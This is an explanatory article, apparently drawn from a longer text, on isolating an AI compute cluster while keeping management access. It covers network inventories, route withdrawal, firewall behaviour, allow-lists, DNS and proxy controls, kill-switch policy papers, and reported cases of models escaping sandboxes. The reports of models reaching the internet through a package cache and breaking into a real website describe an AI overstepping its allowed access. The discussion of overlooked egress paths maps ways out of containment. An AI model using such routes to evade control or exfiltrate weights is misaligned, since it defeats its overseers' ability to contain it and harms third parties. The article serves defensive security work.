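# Network isolation of an AI compute cluster while keeping management access

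## How an AI cluster is connected, and what isolating it means

An AI compute cluster is a large group of servers in one data center that work together to train or run AI models. Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and a big cluster holds thousands of them. Isolating a cluster means cutting or blocking its connections to the outside while the machines stay on. An operator might do this after a break-in, or when an AI agent on the cluster has begun to act on other people's computers. A government might order it for similar reasons, and an inspector might require it under an agreement that limits what a site may compute.

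Administrators and monitors still need a connection to an isolated cluster so they can see what the machines are doing, control them and collect evidence from them. Every path they keep open can break, and an intruder or an AI system can try to use it too. Anyone planning to isolate a cluster therefore first needs an inventory of its networks that shows what each one carries and which of them lead out of the building.

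### The networks of a large cluster

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a blueprint for clusters, the DGX SuperPOD, which customers can build as is or adapt. The version for its Rubin generation of GPUs groups 72 servers of eight GPUs each into a "scalable unit", and 16 units contain 9,216 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes the wiring, and *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* gives most of the speeds. The NVLink and uplink figures in the table come from the edition of *Network Fabrics* for the older GB200 machines.

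| Network | What it carries | Speed | Leads off the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | Data between GPUs in one server or rack | 14,400 Gbit/s per GPU (1.8 TB/s) | No |
| Compute fabric (InfiniBand) | Data between GPUs in different servers | 800 Gbit/s per port, eight ports per server | No |
| Storage network | Training data, saved models | Up to 800 Gbit/s per server, shared with in-band management | Not by itself |
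| In-band management | Job scheduling, software installation, user logins, internet access | 400 Gbit/s per connection | Yes, over the main uplink |
| Out-of-band management | Remote control of servers, switches and power units | 1 Gbit/s per port | Yes, if the customer gives it an uplink |
| Facility systems | Readings and commands for cooling and power | Not stated | Depends on the building |
| WAN uplinks | All traffic to and from the outside | At least two links of 100 Gbit/s | Yes |

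The GPUs running a model exchange data over NVLink and the compute fabric. NVIDIA's *Networking* describes NVLink as making the 72 GPUs of a rack act as one, while InfiniBand connects the racks to each other. Engineers call this east-west traffic, as opposed to the north-south traffic between the cluster and the outside. None of this east-west traffic needs the internet, so a cluster that has lost every external link can keep training at full speed as long as it has data and power.

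The in-band management network is the cluster's ordinary working network and carries most of its contact with the outside. Software in the cluster uses it to fetch packaged programs from NVIDIA's online registry, code from repositories and data from outside sources. Users also reach Slurm and Kubernetes, which assign jobs to machines, through this network. Storage traffic uses the same physical switches but has its own virtual network.

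Out-of-band management is a separate path for controlling the equipment, and it is especially useful when the normal path has failed. It relies mainly on the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor in a server that can monitor, restart and reconfigure it even when the operating system is down. A Rubin server has one BMC for the machine and another on its network card, and NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* shows one in each NVLink switch tray of the GB200 generation. A GB200 rack has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, so it contains at least 27 BMCs, not counting the power equipment, and each is a networked computer that can control the machine it is in.

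This out-of-band network shares some hardware with other traffic, although NVIDIA calls it physically and logically isolated from the production networks. In the same document, it crosses the upper layer of switches as a VXLAN, a virtual network that configuration keeps separate from other traffic on the same hardware. In the GB200 edition, the default handover to the customer's own network also includes some routes to the out-of-band network. Whoever controls the switches can undo separation by configuration, so an isolation plan that relies on it has to start from the actual cables and settings.

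Facility systems are the networked equipment that runs power, cooling, fire safety and doors. Liquid cooling has tied them closely to the computers. According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, a GB300 rack can need up to 142 kW and has leak detection in its trays and in the rack as a whole. Slides by NVIDIA (2025) show flow valves, leak detectors, power monitors and environment sensors connected over Modbus TCP, a simple industrial protocol. A messaging service behind a firewall links the building's management system to the cluster's management software. In the GB200 design, the customer supplies that link at the network edge, alongside the uplinks. Pulling every cable at the edge would therefore also disconnect the cluster's management software from the building's cooling controls.

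The WAN (wide-area network) uplinks connect the site to the internet, a company backbone or another data center. NVIDIA expects the customer to provide a main uplink, which carries the default route (the path for traffic with no more specific route), and encourages a second uplink for management only. Traffic from the cluster to the outside (egress) should pass only through these links, but a vendor's modem or a forgotten line may provide another way out.

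Other blueprints divide the network in a similar way. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, written for cloud providers, has a tenant access network, a secure management network, a cluster interconnect and NVLink. It puts the firewalls in a separate edge cluster and allows for up to 64 blocks of 1,152 GPUs. Cisco's design has compute, north-south and out-of-band networks. An inspector who has learned one layout can expect to recognize the next, although a blueprint is only evidence of what the designer intended.

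### Full isolation, partial isolation and the air gap

Full isolation means that no production traffic crosses the site boundary in either direction. Production traffic is what the cluster exists to handle, such as user requests, model outputs and training data. This definition allows a management uplink, so a fully isolated cluster may still be connected to the outside. Partial isolation blocks all external traffic except for named connections, such as one to a monitoring service. An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a system and the outside, so administrators of an air-gapped cluster have to work on site.

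People use "air-gapped" loosely. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that records a cryptographic fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a cluster, and describes the accelerators as "air-gapped, apart from links eventually passing through" the gateway. By the definitions here, that is partial isolation. The distinction affects inspection because any live link at an air-gapped site is a fault, while at a partially isolated site the inspector has to compare each link with a list and then check what it carries.

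Isolating a cluster also requires deciding where the outside begins. Cankaya and colleagues draw the boundary at the router that connects the site to the wide-area network, and they count links to the company's other locations as outside. That seems right, because a cluster that loses its internet connection but keeps a private line to a sister site with internet access is only one hop further from the internet.

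Isolation can serve three aims, and a measure that achieves one may do little for the others.

Blocking outbound actions and data protects other people's systems from attack. It also prevents thieves from taking the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and prevents an AI system from copying itself elsewhere. A defender with this aim cares about outbound traffic on every link, including the slow ones.

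Blocking incoming commands matters when the person or software directing the activity is outside the cluster. An agent consists of a model plus a "harness", the software that gives the model tasks and carries out its decisions. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, pointed out in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a harness can run anywhere on the internet and can switch to another company's model if its first one disappears. Isolating the cluster would then cut the harness off from one model but leave the rest of the agent intact. Blocking only outbound traffic breaks most ordinary connections, because TCP, the usual internet protocol, needs replies, but a command can still arrive in a single one-way packet.

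The remaining aim is to separate the site from other sites that share its work. A company may split a training run or a customer-facing service across several data centers connected by its own private backbone network. To stop that shared work, or to keep a compromised site from infecting the others, an authority has to cut the private links even if the internet connection is already down.

### Why leave the power on

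*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that officials look for the least disruptive mechanism that will halt an incident, because broader interventions cause more collateral damage. Isolating a cluster may therefore be preferable to switching it off, even though switching it off looks simpler. Network measures can also be narrow or broad, from blocking one internet address to cutting connections among many.

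Preserving evidence is probably the best reason to keep the machines running. NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* lists 20.7 TB of GPU memory in one rack and 75 TB of fast memory in total. This kind of memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a shutdown would erase the running copy of the model, the text an agent was working through, and any passwords or keys it had not written to disk. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu lists the preservation of forensic records among the bill's provisions. ITPro judged in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that it could be months before any such bill became law.

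Cooling is another reason to isolate a cluster rather than cut its power. Nearly all the power a rack draws turns into heat, so the hardware may overheat if the pumps stop while the chips still run on backup power. An isolated site keeps its pumps and sensors working, provided nobody has cut their links by mistake. An abrupt fall in demand can also cause trouble on the wider grid. The newsletter C3, citing a Reuters report, describes a sudden surplus of electricity that forced the grid operator PJM and the utility Dominion Energy to reduce power plant output to avoid the risk of cascading outages.

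A power cut may also fail. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost the grid. They conclude that if an AI system escaped its deployer's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough. They put grid disconnection last in a sequence of six responses, as the least precise and the costliest. Network disconnection is second when a developer or cloud provider acts voluntarily, and fifth when an authority has to compel network carriers, internet exchanges and the data center's landlord.

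These are mostly objections to cutting the supply from outside. An operator who shuts down the racks from within the building doesn't have to deal with backup generators or courts, so the choice depends on the evidence and on how easily the step can be reversed. Reconnecting a cluster requires restoring and checking its links, while restarting one requires booting thousands of machines, replacing whatever fails to come back, and resuming jobs from their last saved state. The less disruption a false alarm causes, the sooner people will act on a suspicion. Colgan and colleagues say that one reason early responses fail is that people are slow to agree on whether a system is out of control.

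Isolating a cluster does not stop the computation inside it. A model can continue to train, and an agent can still write to storage, alter logs, delete evidence or attack the management network from within. Cankaya and colleagues state that monitoring the north-south links does not directly prevent hidden workloads, only the export of their results. If the danger lies in the computation itself, or if a forbidden training run would be just as useful after the links are restored, isolation only gains time. It also requires the defender to know every link. Colgan and colleagues give a missed path as a reason compelled disconnection might fail, a weakness that powering off the servers avoids.

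### Before and after an AI system has spread

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) covers emergency shutdown in a short appendix. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting dangerous AI development. They want governments to be able to quickly shut down, for example, a data center that is running a rogue autonomous AI or one whose AI a criminal is using for a large cyberattack. They write that shutdown is technically fairly straightforward if the AI systems are contained in data centers, but that it is unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that has spread widely across personal computers and other hardware. The drastic options they list for further research in that case are switching off parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic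 pulse weapons, and using pervasive cyber weapons.

Most of the appendix covers cases between those two. Authorities would first have to find the hardware, perhaps by tracing the system's internet address. The hopeful case is that the AI has reached only a few data centers that are easy to locate. If many copies are running on consumer machines or on a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), tracking them down could be effectively impossible. To slow the spread, the appendix suggests finding and fixing software weaknesses in advance and requiring identity checks at services a rogue system would need, such as cloud computing, online finance and freelance work platforms. It also suggests fail-safes in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a failure in one place does not spread.

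This is a list of ideas, which the web page for *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* calls preliminary and relatively nascent. The paper's optimism about the contained case has support. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND told USA Today that at the scale of one building, cutting the power or blocking internet access "could be trivially easy". The Brown paper is about whether an outside authority can force this step on a site whose owner will not or cannot cooperate, so it does not contradict Vermeer. With a willing operator on the premises, the contained case is mostly a technical job.

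The appendix does not discuss network isolation as a separate measure, but its argument implies that isolation is most useful while the system is still in one place. Colgan and colleagues add that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Cutting the network is unlikely to work in that case either.

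### How long a model takes to leave

How fast a copy could get out is a matter of simple arithmetic. If S is the size of the data in bytes and R is the rate of the link in bits per second, the transfer time in seconds is

t = 8S / R

The factor of 8 converts bytes to bits. For 1 TB of model weights (10¹² bytes, or a trillion parameters at one byte each), the formula gives the following times.

| Rate | Where such a rate might occur | Time for 1 TB |
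|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | One uplink at the edge of a data center | 80 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | One out-of-band management port | About 2.2 hours |
| 50 Mbit/s | A mobile modem | About 44 hours |
| 10 kbit/s | A deliberately throttled monitoring link | About 25 years |

R is the rate of the whole path, so the slowest stretch or a slow receiver limits it. Real transfers usually take somewhat longer than the formula gives. Using several links in parallel shortens the time because their rates add up, and so does reducing S, for example by compressing the data or using a smaller model.

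If the weights can be copied out in 80 seconds, people probably won't notice the transfer and cut the uplink in time, so limits on egress have to be in place beforehand. The management network needs the same caution. Its ports are slower than those in the rest of the cluster, but a transfer taking a little over two hours could easily finish during a night shift. The out-of-band switches in NVIDIA's design also have four 100 Gbit/s ports, so with a fast uplink the transfer could take closer to 80 seconds.

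The formula also applies to investigators copying evidence out of the site. Copying the 20.7 TB of GPU memory in one Vera Rubin rack would take about 28 minutes at 100 Gbit/s and 46 hours at 1 Gbit/s, which is a good reason to store most of the evidence inside the site.

Limiting a link's speed can delay the transfer of a large file by decades, but it gives almost no protection against short messages such as commands. One kilobyte can hold a password or an instruction to a waiting program, and it crosses a 10 kbit/s link in 0.8 seconds.

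## Cutting the external links step by step

The inventory has to list every external link before staff cut any of them, because routers automatically switch to another path when a link goes down. A single forgotten link can take over the traffic from all the links that were cut.

### The link inventory

A large cluster may have any of these connections to the outside:

- Internet transit, a paid connection to a provider that carries traffic to and from the whole internet.
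- Peering, a direct connection to another network for traffic between the two.
- Private circuits to the company's other sites, including its backbone.
- Direct cloud connections, which are private lines into a cloud provider's network that bypass the public internet.
- Vendor VPNs (virtual private networks), the encrypted tunnels that suppliers use to maintain their equipment.
- Storage replication, the automatic copying of data to another site or to the cloud.

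Vendor VPNs and storage replication usually run over one of the other links, but they need their own entries. A VPN gives someone outside a way in, and replication can send a complete saved model off the site without anyone logging in.

The internet has two addressing systems, the older IPv4 and the newer IPv6. Many routers carry both over the same cable but filter them with separate rules. A site that blocks only IPv4 may leave the link open to IPv6, so the inventory should record whether each link carries IPv4, IPv6 or both.

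In *CI Fortify* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, asks operators of critical infrastructure to list radio, mobile, satellite and Wi-Fi links too. For each connection, it asks them to record the owner, any outside supplier, the kind of traffic, how badly the organization needs the connection, the router, firewall and VPN settings, and emergency contacts at the other end. An AI operator should also record the exact router and port, so that someone at the equipment can find the right cable.

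Diagrams alone won't produce this list, so links missing from every inventory need a separate search. In *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the example of an unsecured radio link that appears on no network diagram but is still part of the network's edge. In *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure* (2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tells defenders to investigate unexpected tunnels, which wrap one network's traffic inside another's.

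The inventory should also list the services the cluster gets from outside. The Australian Signals Directorate names login systems, name lookup, security certificates, backups and time synchronization as services that networks often share. If the login service is at another site, staff may be unable to log in to the isolated machines after the cut. If the time service is outside, the machines' clocks will slowly drift apart, making it harder to put their log entries in order.

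### Four ways to cut a link

An operator can withdraw the site's routes, filter packets at the edge, shut down router ports or disconnect the fiber.

Internet routing depends on the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)*, a draft revision of the standard by Rekhter, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the protocol's main function as exchanging information about which networks can reach which addresses. A network announces its blocks of addresses, called prefixes, to its neighbors, which pass the announcement on. To withdraw a prefix, the network sends an update that cancels the announcement. Once the cancellation has spread, other networks no longer have a path to those addresses.

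Route withdrawals can spread slowly. *BGP zombies and excessive path hunting* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes a test in which Cloudflare withdrew a prefix but kept announcing a larger block that contained it. Most major networks took around six minutes to drop the old route. In other cases stuck routes caused trouble for more than ten minutes, while a different arrangement of the announcements cut the delay to about 20 seconds. *Hunting stuck routes with the BGP Clock* (Chariton, 2026) describes earlier tests in which some withdrawn prefixes stayed visible for months.

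Most of these stuck routes do not threaten isolation. APNIC Labs, in *BGP Zombies at NANOG 93*, explains that a packet following one will usually reach a router that has processed the withdrawal and will discard the packet. A greater worry is a sister site announcing a larger block that includes the cluster's addresses, because outside traffic will then go to the sister site and may reach the cluster over the company backbone.

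Withdrawing routes also does little to stop outbound traffic, which follows the routes the site has learned from its providers. Software on the cluster could still send data out in packets that need no reply. To stop this by routing, the operator has to delete those learned routes or add a "black hole" route that discards the traffic. The operator also has to remove any static routes, which administrators enter by hand and BGP does not withdraw.

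The simplest packet filter is an access control list on a router, which permits or drops each packet according to its addresses, port numbers and protocol. A stateful firewall also keeps a record of open connections, so it can let replies through. CISA recommends default deny (blocking every connection not expressly permitted) in both directions, and logging everything the rule blocks. At an isolated cluster, this log shows which machines are still trying to connect to the outside.

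The command to shut down a port disables one of the router's connections, stopping all IPv4 and IPv6 traffic on it in both directions. The router at the other end may not detect this immediately if other equipment sits between them. *RFC Errata* (RFC Editor, 2011), a list of corrections to internet standards, states that when that router's timer runs out without a message, it deletes all the routes it learned over that connection.

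A closed port can also reopen by accident. Many routers restore their last saved settings when they restart, so staff have to save the change. CISA advises operators to store router settings centrally and push them to the devices. This is good practice against tampering, but the system will reopen the port unless someone changes the central copy too.

Unplugging the fiber is the only one of these methods that nobody can reverse remotely. Most links use two strands, one for each direction, and staff should unplug both. Switching off the optical equipment is less secure because a carrier, or anyone who controls its power supply, might switch it back on.

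| Method | Speed | How to reverse it | Who could undo it remotely | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | Seconds at the site's own providers, 20 seconds to over 10 minutes elsewhere | Announce the routes again | Anyone who controls the edge routers, or a provider that announces the addresses for the site | Outbound packets, traffic on private circuits, traffic sent to a larger block |
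| Packet filters | Seconds for new connections | Remove the rules | Anyone who controls the router or firewall | Sessions already open on some firewalls, IPv6 if the rules cover only IPv4 |
| Shutting ports | Seconds | Re-enable the ports | Anyone who controls the router or the system that configures it | Nothing on those ports |
| Unplugging fiber | Minutes if staff are on site | Plug it back in by hand | Nobody | Nothing on that fiber |

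The delays elsewhere on the internet come from Cloudflare's tests, and the other times are rough estimates. The Australian Signals Directorate says that operators should not rely solely on access lists, route blocking and black holes in place of physical separation. This is good advice for an AI cluster too, because an intruder or AI agent that has the administrators' passwords can undo routes, filters and port shutdowns in a few minutes.

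### Why a partial block fails

Blocking only inbound connections leaves most of the danger in place. An agent on the cluster can still open a connection to an outside server and receive instructions in the replies, which a stateful firewall lets through because the connection began inside. An inbound block may change very little at a well-designed site. The NCSC recommends that all connections begin inside the protected network, so that no port has to accept connections from outside. This protects against outsiders, but it makes nearly all legitimate traffic, and any malicious traffic that imitates it, outbound.

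Blocking only new connections is not enough, because a firewall may check its rules only when a connection begins. According to *Using flow flush operations in Network Firewall*, from Amazon's cloud company AWS, existing connections continue under the old rules until an administrator flushes them from the firewall's records. AWS also has a firewall around individual virtual machines, and according to *Security group connection tracking*, changing its rules does not immediately interrupt the connections it is tracking. Microsoft describes the same behavior for its Azure cloud. According to Huawei Cloud's *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take Effect*, a change to the outbound rules affects only new connections, while a change to the inbound rules makes the system check existing ones again.

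These are cloud firewalls, and the equipment at the edge of a particular cluster may behave differently, so its operator has to test it. The difference could be serious, because a transfer of the model weights that started just before the new rule took effect could still finish.

VPN tunnels make this worse because the firewall treats a tunnel as a single long-lived connection and can't detect new connections opened inside it. The operator therefore has to either clear the firewall's record of open connections after changing the rules or shut the port.

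### A safe order of operations

In a planned isolation, staff can work in this order:

1. Confirm management access over its own path. An administrator logs in to every edge router through the out-of-band network and checks that the login doesn't depend on a link the team is about to cut.
2. Stop new sessions. The gateways turn away new users, the scheduler accepts no new outside jobs, and the storage team pauses replication. Work in progress can then finish or save its state.
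3. Block both directions. Staff apply default-deny filters for IPv4 and IPv6 on every external port, clear the open sessions and withdraw the site's routes.
4. Shut the ports, and save that change on each router and in any central configuration system.
5. Disconnect the fiber, and label both ends of each cable.
6. Record each step as it happens, with the time, the person, the port and the router's settings before and after.

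Recording is listed last, but it begins with the first step. Without a record, nobody will know what to restore, and investigators won't be able to tell whether the cut or an intruder ended a connection.

This order is too slow in an emergency. A fast uplink can carry a model's weights out within minutes, so an operator who sees a copy in progress should shut the ports at once and apply the filters afterwards. Shutting the ports first is safe only if someone has recently tested the management path. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises keeping a secure paper copy of the plan. A plan stored on the company's internal website could become unreachable when the link to it is cut.

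The administrator checks management access first because she can easily cut off her own session. For example, she may be working from home over a connection that enters the site through the first internet provider. If she shuts that provider's port before the others, she loses control of the router while the other links are still open. Large network operators have locked themselves out in a similar way.

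Changing a firewall rule can also lock out the administrator. AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking* describes a case in which removing the rule that allows remote logins immediately drops the administrator's own session, because the firewall was not tracking it. If the firewall is tracking the session, the administrator stays connected and may discover the problem only after logging out.

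Some routers protect against this mistake by automatically reversing a change unless the administrator confirms it within a few minutes. During an isolation, this feature would reopen the links if the administrator lost the connection before confirming. A separate management path and a person at the router are safer.

### An example with two edge routers

Suppose a cluster has two edge routers, A and B, with a cable between them so that either can take over from the other. Router A has the link to internet provider 1 and a backbone circuit to a sister site. Router B has the link to internet provider 2 and a 10 Gbit/s circuit into a cloud provider's network.

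The network team writes a plan to shut three ports, one for each of the two internet providers and one for the backbone. The plan omits the cloud circuit, which the storage team ordered for copying backups overnight, because the network team forgot about it.

Even with the three ports down, software on the cluster can still reach the company's virtual machines in the cloud. Any of these machines with internet access can relay traffic in both directions. If the cloud network also offers the site a default route, the routers will send all of the cluster's internet traffic that way, including traffic that arrives at router A and crosses the cable to router B. The graphs for both providers and the backbone will still fall to zero, so the cut will look complete. At 10 Gbit/s, 1 TB of weights could leave in a little over 13 minutes.

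An inventory catches the mistake if someone compares it with the plan line by line:

| Link | Router | What it carries | Action in the first plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet provider 1 | A | IPv4 and IPv6 internet traffic | Shut the port |
| Internet provider 2 | B | IPv4 and IPv6 internet traffic | Shut the port |
| Backbone circuit | A | Training traffic to the sister site, administrators' logins | Shut the port |
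| Cloud circuit | B | Storage replication, possibly a default route | None |

The site has four links, but the plan has only three actions. Comparing the two counts reveals the gap only if the inventory draws on more than the memory of the people who wrote the plan. Invoices would show that the company pays for four circuits, router B's list of active ports would show a second external connection, and the cloud account would list the circuit from the other end.

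The table also shows a problem with the order. If the administrator has logged in from the sister site, shutting the backbone port ends her session. In the corrected plan, she connects through the out-of-band network and blocks traffic on all four links. She then shuts both ports on router B, followed by the provider 1 port and the backbone port. A colleague unplugs the four fiber pairs. Finally, she checks both routing tables for any remaining route to the outside, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends.

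### What official guidance says about isolation plans

British and Australian agencies have published detailed advice on planned isolation for operators of operational technology (OT), the equipment that controls physical processes in places such as power grids and water plants. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published its CI Fortify guidance on 13 October 2025. On 15 January 2026 it announced the connectivity principles that the NCSC had produced with agencies in several countries, and on 28 July 2026 the directorate and its international partners added more technical advice on how to isolate a system.

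In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate asks operators to be able to isolate their vital systems "for 3 months while maintaining critical services", and to rebuild those systems completely in case an attacker was inside before the isolation or the isolation is not fully effective. An AI company that had to meet the same standard would need local login and time services, enough staff who can work on site, and three months' worth of spare parts.

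The NCSC describes three strategies for an isolation plan. A site with few internal controls must remove all its external connections, physically or by changing network rules, and the device that enforces those rules must be secure and up to date. A site with better controls can cut off one affected service or supplier and leave the others connected. A site with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, may be able to keep sending out telemetry (measurements and logs) while it cuts all other connections. The NCSC also tells operators to check their supplier contracts, because a technician who normally works remotely may have to come to the site.

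The 2026 Australian advice adds a graduated plan, using a fictional electricity company as an example. The company first disables access for remote workers, then remote access from its own premises. Next it cuts all connections between its office networks and its control systems, followed by lower-priority links to other companies' control systems. The last step is complete isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to define in advance what will trigger each step, and it insists that total isolation of the most vital systems remain the goal. It also recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, since testing only some may not reveal every dependency.

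Much of this advice would suit an AI cluster, but the threat may be different. The guidance is mainly about keeping outsiders away from equipment that the operator trusts. When an AI agent is already acting from inside the cluster, the purpose is to protect everyone else from the agent, and cutting links gradually gives it time to use those that remain. A plan for this case needs a trigger for immediate, complete isolation.

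Long isolation also creates risks. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolated systems miss security updates and that staff will depend on removable media such as USB drives, which can carry malicious software. The machines that scan those drives may not receive updates either.

### Reconnecting the site

Staff who have isolated a cluster will soon be under pressure to reconnect it, so the plan should name the people who can approve this. The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which coordinates cyber security policy for the financial sector among the G7 countries, has published *Reconnection Framework Best Practice* for firms that have disconnected from a hacked partner. Under this framework, the hacked firm assesses the damage, finds the cause, restores its systems to a trusted state and provides assurance that they are safe. Ideally the person accountable for security signs a formal statement,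 and an outside security company may also have to investigate. Each partner then decides for itself whether to reconnect.

Approval to reconnect an AI cluster should come from the operator's accountable executive and from whoever ordered the cut, such as a regulator or inspector. The operator of the network at the other end of each link should also agree. The engineers who do the work can advise, but they shouldn't be the only ones to approve the reconnection. Assurance may be harder to provide than after an ordinary hack. A security company can confirm that it has removed an intruder's software, but if an AI model's behavior was the cause, it is less clear what evidence would show that the model is safe to reconnect.

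The G7 Cyber Expert Group describes reconnecting to a few selected partners first, running test transactions, and extending the connections only after the tests succeed, with closer monitoring throughout. Staff at a cluster can reconnect in the reverse order of the cut. They plug in one fiber while its port is still disabled, then enable the port with the default-deny filters in place. After checking that nothing unexpected crosses the link, they permit one connection and test it. They announce the site's routes last. Cloudflare found that new routes spread without the delays that affect withdrawals, so a mistaken announcement may take effect faster than the operator can withdraw it.

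It makes sense to restore a controlled source of security updates first, because the machines have missed some. The backbone can follow once staff have checked the sister site, which might otherwise reinfect the cluster. Public internet traffic comes next, and each vendor's VPN returns only when someone currently needs it. If staff restore one link at a time, they can trace any suspicious traffic to the link they have just opened.

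When the storage replication link returns, the software may automatically copy out everything that changed during the isolation, including files that an intruder or an AI agent wrote. Staff should keep replication paused until they have examined those files.

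## Keeping some connections open under partial isolation

A site may need partial rather than full isolation, in an emergency or during normal operation, because its alarms go to a security team in another city or its staff log in through a central directory. Partial isolation is harder to get right than unplugging every fiber, because each open connection needs its own rules and software inside the cluster may use it in ways nobody intended.

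Operators can combine an allow-list with proxies, filtered name lookup, internal copies of software, and a cap on how fast data can leave. Each of these controls depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

### Writing the allow-list

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists limits on outbound network access first among its mandatory controls for AI coding agents. If an agent cannot reach arbitrary sites, an attacker who has misled it needs another vulnerability to send data out or open a remote shell. The advice is for developers' tools, but the reasoning also applies to a cluster.

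The strictest way to limit access is default deny with a short allow-list. Each entry should specify a source, a destination, a protocol and an identity:

- The source is the machine that may open the connection. An intruder who takes over that machine gets its permissions as well.
- The destination is the machine at the other end. Large cloud services put many customers behind the same addresses, so an entry meant for the company's own cloud storage may also permit storage that an attacker has rented.
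- The protocol is the kind of traffic, such as web requests or time signals. Simple filters guess it from the port number, and a program can send something else over the same port.
- The identity is proof of who is connecting, usually a certificate backed by a secret key. This keeps out a stranger who has borrowed a permitted address, but it doesn't keep out someone who has stolen the key.

Suppose an operator partially isolates a cluster on 1 March 2027. The allow-list might look like this:

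| Source and destination | Protocol and identity | Reason | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log relay to the company's security center | Encrypted log messages, relay's certificate | Security staff need the site's alarms | Head of security monitoring | 15 March |
| Metrics collector to the operations dashboard | Encrypted web requests, collector's certificate | Engineers elsewhere watch temperatures and power | Data center manager | 15 March |
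| Login gateway to the company directory | Encrypted web requests, gateway's certificate | Staff need their company accounts until a local login service is ready | Head of identity systems | 5 March |
| Site time server to two company time servers | Authenticated time signals, shared key | Log entries from different places need matching times | Network lead | 15 March |
| Download machine to one software supplier | Encrypted web requests, supplier's certificate | The site needs an urgent security update | Head of platform engineering | 2 March, after two hours |
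| Inspector's office to the evidence server | Encrypted file transfer, inspector's hardware key | The inspector collects agreed records | Compliance officer | 8 March |

Only the inspector's connection starts outside the site, and no GPU server is listed as a source. The GPU servers send their logs and readings to other machines inside the site, which pass them on, so a program running next to the model has no permission of its own to connect outside. User traffic and storage replication are not listed because the site can do without them for two weeks.

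The owner of a connection has to justify it at renewal. Without an owner and an expiry date, a temporary permission can last for years because nobody is sure what removing it would break. The firewall should close expired entries automatically, but if the login entry expires before the local login service is ready, staff may be locked out. The owner therefore needs a day's warning, and the site needs an emergency account that works locally.

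NVIDIA recommends requiring approval each time an agent tries to do something that breaks isolation, and rejects letting one approval cover repeated actions. An operator can approve each software download, but not every message from a log relay that sends several a second. The relay's connection has to be limited by an early expiry date and a narrow destination instead.

### Proxies, name lookup and copies of software

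A proxy is a machine that makes web requests for other machines. It can permit one site and refuse the rest, and if it decrypts the traffic it can also check what each request contains. Many programs use a proxy only because a setting points them to it, so the firewall has to block every other route out of the cluster. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale that rates the strength of such controls from 0 to 4, where a proxy that a program can ignore scores 1.

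The proxy also needs limits on its own traffic. It has internet access, and software in the cluster can use that access by taking over the proxy or getting it to forward forbidden requests. If a separate firewall lets the proxy reach only the approved sites, even an intruder who controls the proxy can't connect to others.

Name lookup is easier to overlook. Computers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn names, such as a supplier's domain name, into numerical addresses. A machine called a resolver answers the queries it can and forwards the rest to outside servers, so small messages go out and replies come back in. A cluster whose firewall blocks every direct connection may still have a path to the internet through its resolver.

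A DNS filter forwards queries only for approved names and record types. The operator has to trust whoever runs the approved domains, and anyone they allow to run servers under those domains. A site with only a few permitted destinations can instead stop forwarding queries and keep a fixed list of names and addresses, but someone then has to correct the list whenever a supplier changes an address.

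A fixed list also prevents a rarer accident, in which a model attacks a real website that has the same domain name as a fictional target. OpenAI reported that this happened in a hacking exercise run by its evaluation partner Irregular. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them, and one of them broke into the real website, mistaking it for part of the exercise. A resolver with a fixed list would not have returned the real site's address.

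AI work also depends on many software packages, which engineers normally download as needed. An isolated site can run a pull-through cache, which downloads a package from the internet the first time someone requests it and keeps a copy. This is convenient, but the cache needs an outside connection and uses it whenever software in the cluster requests a package it doesn't have. A static mirror is safer because it holds only what staff have loaded onto it and needs no outside connection. In the sample allow-list, the download machine fetches the update, and staff check its signature and scan it before copying it to the mirror.

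The mirror's contents still go out of date, and staff may load a malicious package onto it without noticing. Training and test jobs should be able to read from the mirror but not write to it, because any shared place where they can leave files lets them exchange messages.

### Two escapes at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI twice lost containment of models that it believed it had cut off from the internet. Both times, the models got out through a service that the operator had deliberately left available.

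OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions a model chooses. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) states that the models had no direct internet access in the test behind the July incident. But they could install software from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory worked as a pull-through cache and had its own internet connection.

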